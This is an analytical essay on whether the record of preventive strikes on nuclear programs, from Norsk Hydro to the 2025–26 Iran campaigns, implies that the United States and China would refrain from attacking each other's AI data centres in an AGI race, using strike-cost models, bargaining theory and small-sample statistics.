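# Whether the record of preventive strikes on weak states generalizes to AI competition

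## The record of preventive strikes and the inference drawn from it

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability, launched because the attacker thinks acting later would be worse. Since 1942, states have attacked nuclear facilities in German-occupied Norway, Iraq, Iran, Syria and Israel, often, but not always, as prevention. No state has bombed the United States, the Soviet Union or China to keep it from building nuclear weapons.

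Analysts now use this history to judge whether the United States or China, which are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, would attack the other's AI data centres if it feared that its rival was about to take a permanent lead. Some think the nuclear record gives good grounds for expecting restraint. Others think the record cannot support any such forecast because it is too short and the attackers in its cases risked too little.

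### The terms of the dispute

A preemptive strike is an attack made because the attacker believes its rival is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, traces preventive strikes instead to "the desire to fight sooner rather than later". It takes its standard examples of both from Israel. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War, was preemptive because Israel expected an Egyptian attack. Its 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running, was preventive because it was aimed at weapons Iraq might later make with the reactor. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one. Israel pleaded self-defence in 1981, but the UN Security Council condemned the raid. Politicians blur the two terms, as the US National Security Strategy of 2002 did by using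 "preemption" for both.

States launch preventive strikes because they expect a power shift, a change in the relative strength of two states that may be under way or only foreseen. In 1981 Israel was the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and an Iraqi bomb would have ended that.

A rising state might avert an attack by promising not to exploit its new strength, but it usually cannot make that promise believable, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Osirak is a good example because Iraq had given a promise of sorts. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The political scientist Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the safeguards did not change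 Israel's mind about what Saddam Hussein intended.

A great power is a state that can do severe military harm to any other state. Since 1945, the relevant great powers have had nuclear weapons or been close to having them. The United States and China also have a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Missile submarines are the clearest example, because an enemy that destroyed every American airfield and missile silo would still face the submarines it had not found.

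Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, such as a single system that could replace a chemist, a programmer and a military planner. If the United States or China reached AGI well before the other, the resulting shift in power could be of the kind that has led to strikes before. It would bring the same commitment problem, because neither country could put much trust in the other's promise never to use such a system against it.

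### What states have attacked

Fuhrmann's survey covers the attacks up to 2007, and the strikes on Iran bring the list to November 2026.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Already at war? | Target state had nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway; a ferry carrying heavy water | Yes | No |
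| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak, Iraq | Yes | No |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak, Iraq | No active fighting | No |
| From March 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Yes | No |
| January–February 1991 | United States and allies | Tuwaitha research centre and other sites, Iraq | Yes | No |
| February 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor, Israel | Yes; Iraq was already firing missiles at Israel | Yes |
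| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Cease-fire | No |
| December 1998 | United States and Britain | A plant with machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | Cease-fire | No |
| September 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | No active fighting | No |
| From 13 June 2025 | Israel | Natanz, Isfahan and other sites, Iran | No; the strikes began a twelve-day war | No |
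| 21 June 2025 | United States | Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran | Joined Israel's war | No |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel | Natanz, Isfahan and weapons-research sites, Iran | No; talks were under way | No |

The wartime attacks differed in how much they aimed to stop a weapon. The Allies made a sustained effort against the Norwegian plant because they believed it was the main chokepoint of Germany's bomb program. A British commando raid failed in 1942, an air raid with hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry on which the Germans were moving heavy water out of the country. The Iranian jets that hit Osirak in 1980 were on their way home from another bombing raid and did little damage. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. In 1991 American aircraft did set out to destroy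 Iraq's nuclear program, but many of their bombs missed, and some facilities survived because the United States did not know about them.

RAND distinguishes attacks of this kind from preventive attacks and calls them "operational preemption," meaning action during a war that weakens the enemy before its next move. The two attacks on Iraq during the 1990s cease-fire are also hard to classify. The United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah in 1993 to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors. The stated aim of the 1998 campaign was to degrade Iraq's weapons programs, but it hit only one plant of any nuclear relevance.

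Apart from those cases, states have opened hostilities by attacking a nuclear program four times, and Israel took part each time. The targets were Osirak in 1981, al Kibar in 2007, and Iran in two campaigns.

Israel did not attack Fordow in June 2025, but the United States bombed it eight days after the first Israeli strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* lists Natanz and Isfahan as the other American targets. The 2026 campaign went well beyond nuclear sites to Iran's leaders, missile factories and military bases, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, published on the campaign's first day. Israel had apparently hit four nuclear-related sites by 5 March, according to FDD's *Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Sites Signal Resolve To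 End Tehran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Tehran. Neither campaign struck Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. In early November 2026, President Trump said that American forces "might have to go after" it, according to Cook (2026), *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*. On 19 November, Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

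Russia's attacks on the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia plants in 2022 are missing from the table because Ukraine had no weapons program for Russia to stop.

Governments have also considered strikes and then dropped them: Egypt against Dimona in 1967, India against Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, Pakistan against Indian installations in 1984, the Soviet Union against South Africa in the 1970s, and the United States against North Korea in 1994. The United States and the Soviet Union also each considered striking China, at different times.

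### How scholars have counted

Two datasets cover this history, and they count such different things that a claim true of one can be false of the other.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so, to learn what sets these cases apart. In a working paper with the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) called the project the first "large-n" analysis of the question, meaning one that compares many cases statistically instead of studying a few closely. Their own explanation was threat, so they expected a nuclear program to draw attack when the two states had fought before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policy interests diverged. They tested this against other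 explanations, including the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

Because completed strikes are so rare, it makes sense to count planned strikes too. India's plans to attack the Kahuta plant count under this rule, though no aircraft ever bombed it, and they are evidence about what brings a government close to striking. But someone has to judge when a government's interest became serious. The count also omits plans that are still secret, and nobody knows how many there are.

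The dataset has two limits that matter for any argument about great powers. It stops in 2000, before al Kibar and the strikes on Iran. More importantly, Fuhrmann and Kreps included only targets without nuclear weapons, so the data cannot show how much protection nuclear weapons give. Fuhrmann's later survey does describe several plans to attack nuclear-armed states, as well as Iraq's missile attack on Dimona, which came nowhere near doing any harm there.

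Nuclear policy researcher Doreen Horschig uses a broader definition in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*. She counts state-sanctioned uses of force against the materials, people or buildings of a nuclear weapons program, provided they were covert, had a strategic purpose and used unconventional means. This includes limited military strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and the killing of scientists, but not economic sanctions. She excludes operations that a state only considered, such as the Kahuta plans, and counts 70 operations up to 2023.

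In Horschig's (2024) dataset, *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, assassination is the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyber weapons and, more recently, drones. Many of her cases are therefore not bombing raids, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist often called the father of Iran's weapons project. Many entries rest on suspicion because few governments admit to such operations, and the total would be much smaller without the attacks that observers attribute to Israel. She finds a slight upward trend, with fifteen cases in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. Some of that rise could be because covert operations have become harder to keep out of the news.

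Unlike Fuhrmann and Kreps, Horschig includes targets that already have nuclear weapons. She lists alleged American interference with North Korean missile tests and an attempt by Russian hackers in 2022 to get into three US national laboratories. The laboratory case is weak because, as Horschig says, nobody knows what the hackers were after, and it may have been ordinary spying. Fuhrmann's survey contains only one attack with bombs or missiles on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, and it missed. There have been several attacks if the definition also covers cyberattacks, as Horschig's does.

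### The inference, step by step

The argument that this history would also protect AI programs can be set out in four steps.

1. States have struck the nuclear programs only of weak states without nuclear weapons. *(Mostly accepted, with exceptions.)*
2. They spared great powers because attacking them would have cost too much. *(Disputed.)*
3. The same costs protect today's leading AI powers, the United States and China. *(Disputed.)*
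4. Strikes on American or Chinese AI programs are therefore unlikely. *(Disputed, because it depends on steps 2 and 3.)*

Step 1 is false as worded, because Germany in 1942 was a great power and Israel in 1991 had nuclear weapons. Neither case weakens the argument much. The Allies were already in a total war with Germany, so raiding one more plant added almost nothing to their risk, and Iraq was already firing missiles at Israeli cities. A more careful version is that, outside a war already under way, states have bombed only the nuclear programs of weak, non-nuclear states. The table contains no exceptions, though few cases are left to support this version.

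Serious disagreement begins with the claim about cost. Fuhrmann writes that Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military costs too high. Horschig considers airstrikes on the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed states unlikely because the risk of escalation and the damage to the attacker's reputation would be extreme. The abstract of *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* adds some formal support. It reports, from a bargaining model of war, that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power between the two states is larger, in part because the cost of war varies with that gap. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers in their data.

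The record also fits explanations that have little to do with the risk to the attacker. None of the non-nuclear states struck in Fuhrmann's survey was a democracy. If regime type explains the strikes, China has less protection than the argument assumes. Feasibility may also explain the record. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had a single main facility, so one raid could set the whole program back, whereas a mature program spreads over many sites. If great powers escaped attack because their programs were too dispersed to destroy, the chance of a strike on a leading AI program would depend more on how many data centres it relies on and how exposed they are than on how many warheads the country owns.

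Step 3 extends the argument from reactors to data centres, and part of it is hard to fault. A bombing raid on Chinese or American soil risks war between nuclear powers, whatever the building is for. But leaders also weigh what a strike would gain, and those who believed that AGI mattered more than any one rival's nuclear arsenal might accept a risk that earlier leaders refused. They might also reduce the risk by using sabotage short of war, meaning covert or deniable harm, such as a cyberattack, that the victim may not answer with military force. Horschig's data include dozens of covert operations against nuclear programs, most of which did not start a war.

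"Unlikely", in step 4, is a probability judgment based on a list of rare events, and such judgments tend to become unreliable over time. Before the strikes on Iran, Horschig called an airstrike by a nuclear-armed state on a non-nuclear one that was seeking the bomb "still unlikely but not out of the question". Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, have since carried out two campaigns of such strikes. Iran was a weak state, like earlier targets, so those campaigns do not contradict the claim that great powers are safe. But they do suggest caution about using an event's rarity to judge how soon the next one will come.

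## The view that great powers are spared because striking them costs too much

Analysts who expect restraint over AI cite the rarity of past strikes and also offer an explanation for it. They think states hold back when they expect to lose more than they gain. The likely losses from an attack looked smaller than the gains in the case of Iraq or Syria, but far larger in the case of the Soviet Union or China. If this explanation is correct, the small number of cases matters less, because the same calculation can be applied to AI.

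### The strike condition

A strike pays only if the expected loss it averts exceeds its expected cost:

s × q × L > K + r × D

- L is the loss that the attacker fears, for example having to live next to a hostile state with nuclear weapons.
- q is the chance that the rival's program would bring that loss if nobody stopped it.
- s is the chance that the strike stops the program durably. A raid that sets the rival back six months does not count.
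- K is the direct cost of the attack, including lost aircraft and diplomatic damage.
- r is the chance of major retaliation.
- D is the damage that such retaliation would do.

The table applies the condition to two imaginary targets. These are invented numbers, and they show only the structure of the argument.

| | Weak target | Nuclear-armed target |
|---|---|---|
| s, chance of durable success | 0.5 | 0.3 |
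| q, chance that the program brings the loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L, the loss | 100 | 100 |
| K, direct cost | 1 | 5 |
| r, chance of major retaliation | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| D, damage from retaliation | 20 | 500 |
| Expected loss averted | 10 | 6 |
| Expected cost | 1.4 | 155 |

The strike on the weak state averts about seven times as much loss as it causes, while the strike on the nuclear-armed state causes about 26 times as much as it averts, almost entirely because of r × D.

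Both results survive large changes in the inputs. An attacker that cut its estimate of q for the weak target from 20 per cent to 3 per cent would still come out slightly ahead, so even thin evidence can be enough to favor striking a weak state. Against the nuclear-armed state, even if the strike were certain to work and the program were certain to bring the loss, the attacker would avert a loss of 100 but incur losses of 155. With s and q at their table values, it would come out ahead only if it put the chance of major retaliation below one in 500. That result could change if L were many times larger, as some people expect of a rival's AGI, or if sabotage let the attacker do the damage with almost no risk of retaliation.

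The condition compares striking only with doing nothing. A government can also negotiate or wait for better intelligence, so a strike that meets the condition may still be a bad idea. The condition also omits the possibility that a failed attack makes the victim more determined, which would lower the value of striking.

Some people think AI could give one state a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. A rival of the United States might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, lists these doubts. In the case of AI, q is the product of the probabilities the rival assigns to these three steps. A government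 that put them at 80, 50 and 50 per cent would arrive at a q of 0.2, although it considered none of the steps unlikely. If it also expected to catch up eventually, L would be smaller too.

The threat of retaliation may not deter a raid on a data centre, because a country that answers with nuclear weapons invites its own destruction. The victim might accept the loss instead, and the attacker might count on that. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, an article on nuclear escalation, argues that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent with a second-strike capability unless its own existence were at stake. But it also argues that any conventional fight between nuclear-armed states could escalate by accident or through misjudgment, and that this danger keeps the peace. The r in the strike condition should therefore cover escalation that neither government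 chooses as well as retaliation that one of them orders.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. This may not count against the account, because none of the non-nuclear targets they studied could threaten anything like a D of 500. Governments may disregard moderate retaliation and still take nuclear retaliation very seriously.

Some statistical evidence covers both states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research project at George Washington University, summarized cross-national research on nuclear programs and the onset of militarized conflict. The closer a state comes to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater the risk that another state attacks it, especially over territory. Once it has them, the risk drops dramatically, as the strike condition predicts, though not below the risk for states that never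 sought the bomb. But the analysis counts militarized conflict in general, most of which does not involve bombing a reactor. The risk that remains after a state acquires nuclear weapons is also a reason not to treat them as complete protection.

### Why weakness invites attack

In *Unfair fights* (2017), the political scientist Robert Schub uses a bargaining model to link preventive conflict to large initial gaps in power. He disputes the long-held scholarly view that war is likely when a rising state is about to draw level with a dominant one.

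Schub's *Unfair Fights*, an undated Harvard poster on the same project, summarizes the model. A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide a resource in every round. A proposes a split, and B accepts it or fights. War reduces B's payoff by c, and the winner keeps the whole resource permanently. A would win a war in the first round with probability p₁ and in any later round with a higher probability, p₂. Both states value the next round's resource at a fraction δ of this round's.

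Suppose A makes the most generous offer it can in the first round and gives B everything, which is worth 1. From the second round on, A is stronger and will give B only as much as B could get by fighting, which comes to (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. Because of the commitment problem, B would not believe a promise of more. B does better by fighting at once if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

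which simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the size of the power shift, with the future discounted. The right side depends on B's cost of war. Since p₁ does not appear on the right, the initial balance of power has no effect on how large a shift B will tolerate. In this standard version, B is as willing to attack a near-equal as a weak state if the shift is the same size.

Schub first lets the cost of war depend on the opponent, since fighting China costs more than fighting Nauru. The shift that B will tolerate then grows with A's initial strength. Schub also adds uncertainty about the war's outcome. The variance of that outcome is p₁(1 − p₁), which is 0.09 when A has a 10 per cent chance of winning and 0.25 when the odds are even. A cautious government will tolerate more decline to avoid that gamble. Up to parity, both changes imply that it takes a larger shift to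 start a war between equals than between a strong state and a weak one. The second effect reverses once A is the favourite.

To test this, Schub examined 113 cases in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear program and might therefore expect the balance of power to shift against it. He measured initial strength by military spending and controlled for factors including whether the states were neighbours, their regime types and how long the shift was likely to last. He used two pairs of states to show the size of the effect. Egypt and Iraq were near parity between 1976 and 2002, with Egypt accounting for 44 per cent of their combined military spending. Between 1987 and 2000, the United States accounted for 98 per cent of its combined military spending with Iraq. Moving from the first balance to the second raised the estimated chance of preventive conflict from 16 per cent to about 37 per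 cent.

Schub's "preventive conflict" probably includes many clashes smaller than raids on nuclear sites, since only a handful of those raids have occurred and he gives a pair near parity a 16 per cent chance of conflict. His result is evidence about when declining states turn to force, and only indirectly about when they bomb a reactor. Schub also notes that states do not acquire nuclear programs at random. If the gap in power affects which states try for the bomb, comparing weak and strong proliferators could be misleading.

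Schub counts his result as good news for the United States and China, because near parity only a large shift in power brings on a preventive war. But people who worry about AGI expect a shift that large.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also found that the declining side started fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller. Participants played a two-stage bargaining game in which a rising power made offers and a declining power accepted or fought. The odds of winning moved towards the rising power between the stages. Participants did not risk anything like the loss of a city, so the experiment bears on the gains from fighting but provides little evidence about the costs.

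The two worked cases above used the same L for the weak target and the nuclear-armed one. *Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) gives a reason to think that L is usually larger for weak targets. A new weapon shifts the balance of power most when its owner starts out weak. As an invented example, suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that a bomb adds 50 units. A state with 5 units facing a rival with 95 goes from a 5 per cent chance to about 37 per cent. A state with 95 units facing a rival with 95 goes from 50 per cent to about 60. The first rival therefore loses about three times as much as the second from the same bomb.

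Debs and Monteiro also explain why an attacker might act on poor evidence. If everyone could see a weak state arming, the threat of an attack would usually stop it without a war. But if the weak state can hide its program, it may hope to finish its weapon before anyone can stop it. Its stronger rival knows this and may strike on suspicion, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. The strike condition gives the same result, since a 3 per cent suspicion was enough to justify a strike when the cost was only 1.4.

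AI progress is also hard to observe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way intelligence services count aircraft or missiles. This uncertainty would make an attack on a weak state more likely, but it would probably make an attack on the United States or China less likely, since few leaders would accept an expected cost of 155 on a suspicion.

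Together, these arguments strengthen the case that weak states are at risk and great powers are not, but they also make it harder to say why. Weak states were less dangerous to strike, and there was also more reason to strike them, because a weapon in their hands would have changed more. Both explanations fit every strike on a weak state and every decision to leave a strong one alone.

The reason great powers have not struck each other matters for AI. If the main reason was cost, the United States and China are well protected. But if it was mainly that one more weapon would not have changed much between them, that reason would disappear if leaders came to believe that AGI could let a near-equal dominate them.

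### North Korea

To separate the two causes, we need a state that was weak enough for a bomb to transform its position but still very dangerous to attack. North Korea in 1994 comes closest. Its economy was failing, it had lost its Soviet patron, and American intelligence thought it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs at most. The core of its nuclear program was at one site, Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. That spring, technicians unloaded spent fuel from the reactor there and could have extracted enough plutonium from it for several more bombs.

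But Seoul, with more than ten million people, is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korea had artillery and rockets dug in within range.

The Pentagon, under Secretary of Defense William Perry, prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. Perry and Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries at the time, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2002 that they had been confident aircraft could destroy the reactor without spreading radiation, but had expected that the raid might well set off a war. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, American commanders thought such a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first ninety days, not counting civilians. Instead of ordering the strike, President Clinton pursued sanctions and considered sending reinforcements. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and opened the way to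 a deal, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor.

Thirteen years later Israel bombed al Kibar, a Syrian reactor that American intelligence described as very similar to the one at Yongbyon, which had not been bombed. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, but Israel kept quiet about the raid to make it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate, and he didn't.

The rival explanations for the historical pattern fit this case poorly. North Korea was an autocracy that had fought a war against the United States, so regime type and past hostility pointed towards an attack. Its program was concentrated enough to destroy, as far as American planners knew. The gap in military spending between the two countries was about as lopsided as the one between the United States and Iraq, so Schub's measure of asymmetry would also have predicted conflict. North Korea differed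 in its ability to devastate Seoul. In the strike condition, raising r to 0.5 and D to 50 for the weak target in the table increases the expected cost from 1.4 to 26, while the averted loss stays at 10.

This is the best single case for the cost explanation, but it leaves some questions unresolved. The freeze removed the immediate reason to strike, and nobody knows what Clinton would have done if Pyongyang had rejected the deal. South Korea's president opposed an attack that would have harmed his own people, but that is a different restraint on Washington from fear for American cities. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China. And Washington was considering sanctions that Pyongyang had said it would treat as an act of war, so the risk did not rule out every dangerous step.

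North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States did not attack then, or in 2017, when officials in the first Trump administration discussed a limited strike. But by that time North Korea had nuclear weapons, so US restraint no longer shows what artillery alone could deter.

North Korea's conventional weapons at least helped deter an attack in 1994. China and the United States can each threaten far more damage. Anyone who thinks the threat of retaliation explains why North Korea was spared has good reason to think the same explanation applies to China and the United States.

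### Applying the calculation to AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, is the most direct application of this reasoning to AI. They set the technical questions aside and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued. RAND's later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

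Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the framework at some length in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). As he reports it, the pressure for a preventive attack depends on four variables, and each has a rough counterpart in the strike condition.

| Burdette and Demelash's variable | Nearest term in the strike condition |
|---|---|
| The characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power | L |
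| The effectiveness of different preventive strategies | s |
| The costs of those strategies | K and r × D |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | q |

The last variable, q, covers war and also excessive demands that a state expects it could not refuse once its rival is stronger. A government that thinks a clash is coming anyway has less to lose by fighting early. The value of q is high between sworn enemies and low between, say, Britain and France, though each could destroy the other's cities.

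The first variable has several parts. Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect these changes to come fast and the first country to develop AGI to keep its lead. Speed matters because if AGI took ten years to spread through a rival's factories and armed forces, the country behind could hope to catch up and would lose little by waiting. It would have no such hope if an AI system rapidly improved itself and changed the military balance within months.

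Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to an attack. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The abstract of the later version makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", a broader category than war.

The second finding may seem backwards. A country that loses its monopoly falls from dominance to something like equality, but one that fails to prevent a rival's monopoly may end up at the rival's mercy, which is surely a greater loss. On L alone, a country should have a stronger motive to prevent a rival's monopoly than to preserve its own.

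The other terms in the strike condition have the opposite effect, and they plausibly explain the finding. Before anyone has AGI, the country that is behind would be attacking a rival that may already be stronger, to stop a technology that may not work as its enthusiasts expect. A country that has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it no longer has to guess at that part of q. If AGI has also made it much stronger, its attack is more likely to succeed and it has less to fear from the response. The two countries would then resemble Schub's dangerous case, in which a dominant state confronts a weaker one that is about to rise. Clark concludes that a country is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful.

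How far this goes depends on whether AGI would lower r × D. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with massive advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, an AGI monopoly would raise the chance of an attack on a small or non-nuclear state much more than the chance of one on China or the United States.

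Expectations about the battlefield can also lower L. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI would run into many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war difficult. Policymakers who accepted this would have little reason to start a preventive war over AGI.

Rendall and colleagues regard an AI race as very dangerous, but they share much of this scepticism about preventive war. They expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every strategically important field, to dismiss it as science fiction. They doubt that a cyberattack alone would eliminate a rival's program. And they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks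 harmless. Training a language model does not look like fuelling a missile, and a government that bombed an AI company would have trouble persuading its allies or its own public that it had acted in self-defence. But Rendall and colleagues add that states might accept a risk of nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

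Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low-probability end of the debate. They place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the other end. Those three proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage should deter any state from seeking AI dominance. Patell and Guest themselves think a frightened government could decide that the risk of nuclear escalation is worth taking.

If this explanation is right, governments can also make attacks less likely by changing the terms of the calculation. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, sorts the options into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial includes hardening or hiding AI facilities and mainly lowers s. Punishment means threatening retaliation, which raises r × D, although the threat is weaker if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Reassurance, such as sharing technology, makes the status quo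 less frightening, which lowers q.

Burdette and Demelash favour a form of denial. If reaching AGI requires ever larger data centres, they recommend making them dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the second worked case, cutting s from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the averted loss from 6 to 2. That reduction hardly matters when the cost is 155, but it could matter a good deal if the attacker thought L was in the thousands.

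In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash describe when leaders "might roll the iron dice" despite the costs. Leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. A Chinese or American leader could perhaps come to believe the first two, but the third is harder to believe about an opponent whose missile submarines are still at sea.

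## The reply that the record is small and drawn from cheap cases

Sceptics can accept the strike condition, which says that leaders attack when they expect to prevent more loss than they cause. They also agree that a raid on China or the United States would lead to far greater losses than the raid on Osirak did. But they object that few leaders, if any, have had to decide whether to strike when both the loss they feared and the losses from striking were enormous. Nobody knows how large the expected losses from a strike would have to be to deter a leader in that position.

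One leader might order any strike whose expected harm is smaller than the loss it averts. Another might apply the same test but also refuse any strike with an expected harm above 50, whatever is at stake. In the two worked cases above, both leaders would attack the weak target, where a strike has an expected harm of 1.4 and averts a loss of 10, and both would leave the nuclear-armed target alone, where the figures are 155 and 6. We could not tell the two leaders apart from a record made up of such cases. They would act differently only if L for the nuclear-armed target rose from 100 to about 2,600, because 0.3 × 0.2 × 2,600 is 156, just above the expected harm of 155. Anyone who expects restraint over AI is assuming either that real leaders resemble the second one or that they will never believe the loss would be that large.

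### How little an unbroken record can prove

Suppose that great powers have had n independent opportunities to bomb another great power's nuclear program, and that each opportunity carried the same chance p of an attack. The chance of getting through all of them without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

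p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent opportunities without a strike | 95% upper bound on the chance per opportunity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Since 1945, officials are known to have weighed such an attack in three settings: the United States against the Soviet Union, the United States against China, and the Soviet Union against China. Counting the American debates before and after the first Soviet test in 1949 separately makes four. Reaching ten would require counting several crises between the same two countries as separate opportunities. With only three or four opportunities, the record is as compatible with a better-than-even chance of attack each time as with a chance of almost zero.

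Statistical studies of war often count each pair of states once per year, which makes n look much larger. Three pairs of great powers over forty years give 120 observations without a strike, and the formula then puts the upper bound at about 2.5 per cent a year. But whatever prevented an American strike on Soviet reactors in 1975 was still present in 1976, including the same missiles and many of the same officials, so the second year adds very little evidence. In most years, nobody senior in either capital was proposing an attack, so deterrence was not tested.

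Survey statisticians have a standard correction for repeated observations of the same group. If N observations come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, they carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 120 observations in groups of 40, that is about six if ρ is 0.5 and about three if ρ is 0.9. A researcher would have to assume a value for ρ, because it can't be estimated from a record in which the outcome never varies.

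Even the bounds in the table generously assume that p would be the same in a crisis over AGI as in the crises of the Cold War. If leaders thought the stakes were much higher, the Cold War opportunities would be a sample from a different population, so the bounds would not apply to AGI.

### Leaders choose the cheap cases

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the factor under study also determines which cases enter the sample. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, notes that many of the samples used to study international politics result from some selection process. Leaders order a strike when they expect their losses to be small relative to what it achieves. The strikes in the record therefore mostly involved small losses, and they show only that leaders would accept losses at least that large. Similarly, a customer who buys a loaf for a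 pound might have been willing to pay five.

The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. After the al Kibar raid, few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to keep inspectors from learning more. Yet Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after Osirak that Iraqi bombs would have brought another Holocaust. If he believed that, he would presumably have accepted far greater losses than the raid brought, but Osirak cannot show whether he would have.

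Strikes that leaders refused suggest what consequences they were unwilling to accept. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor at al Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". India held back from bombing Kahuta partly because officials feared international condemnation. So at least some leaders gave up strikes over consequences far less severe than nuclear war. But the reactor threatened Israel much more than it threatened the United States, so Bush's refusal is weak evidence of what a president would do if American survival seemed to be at stake.

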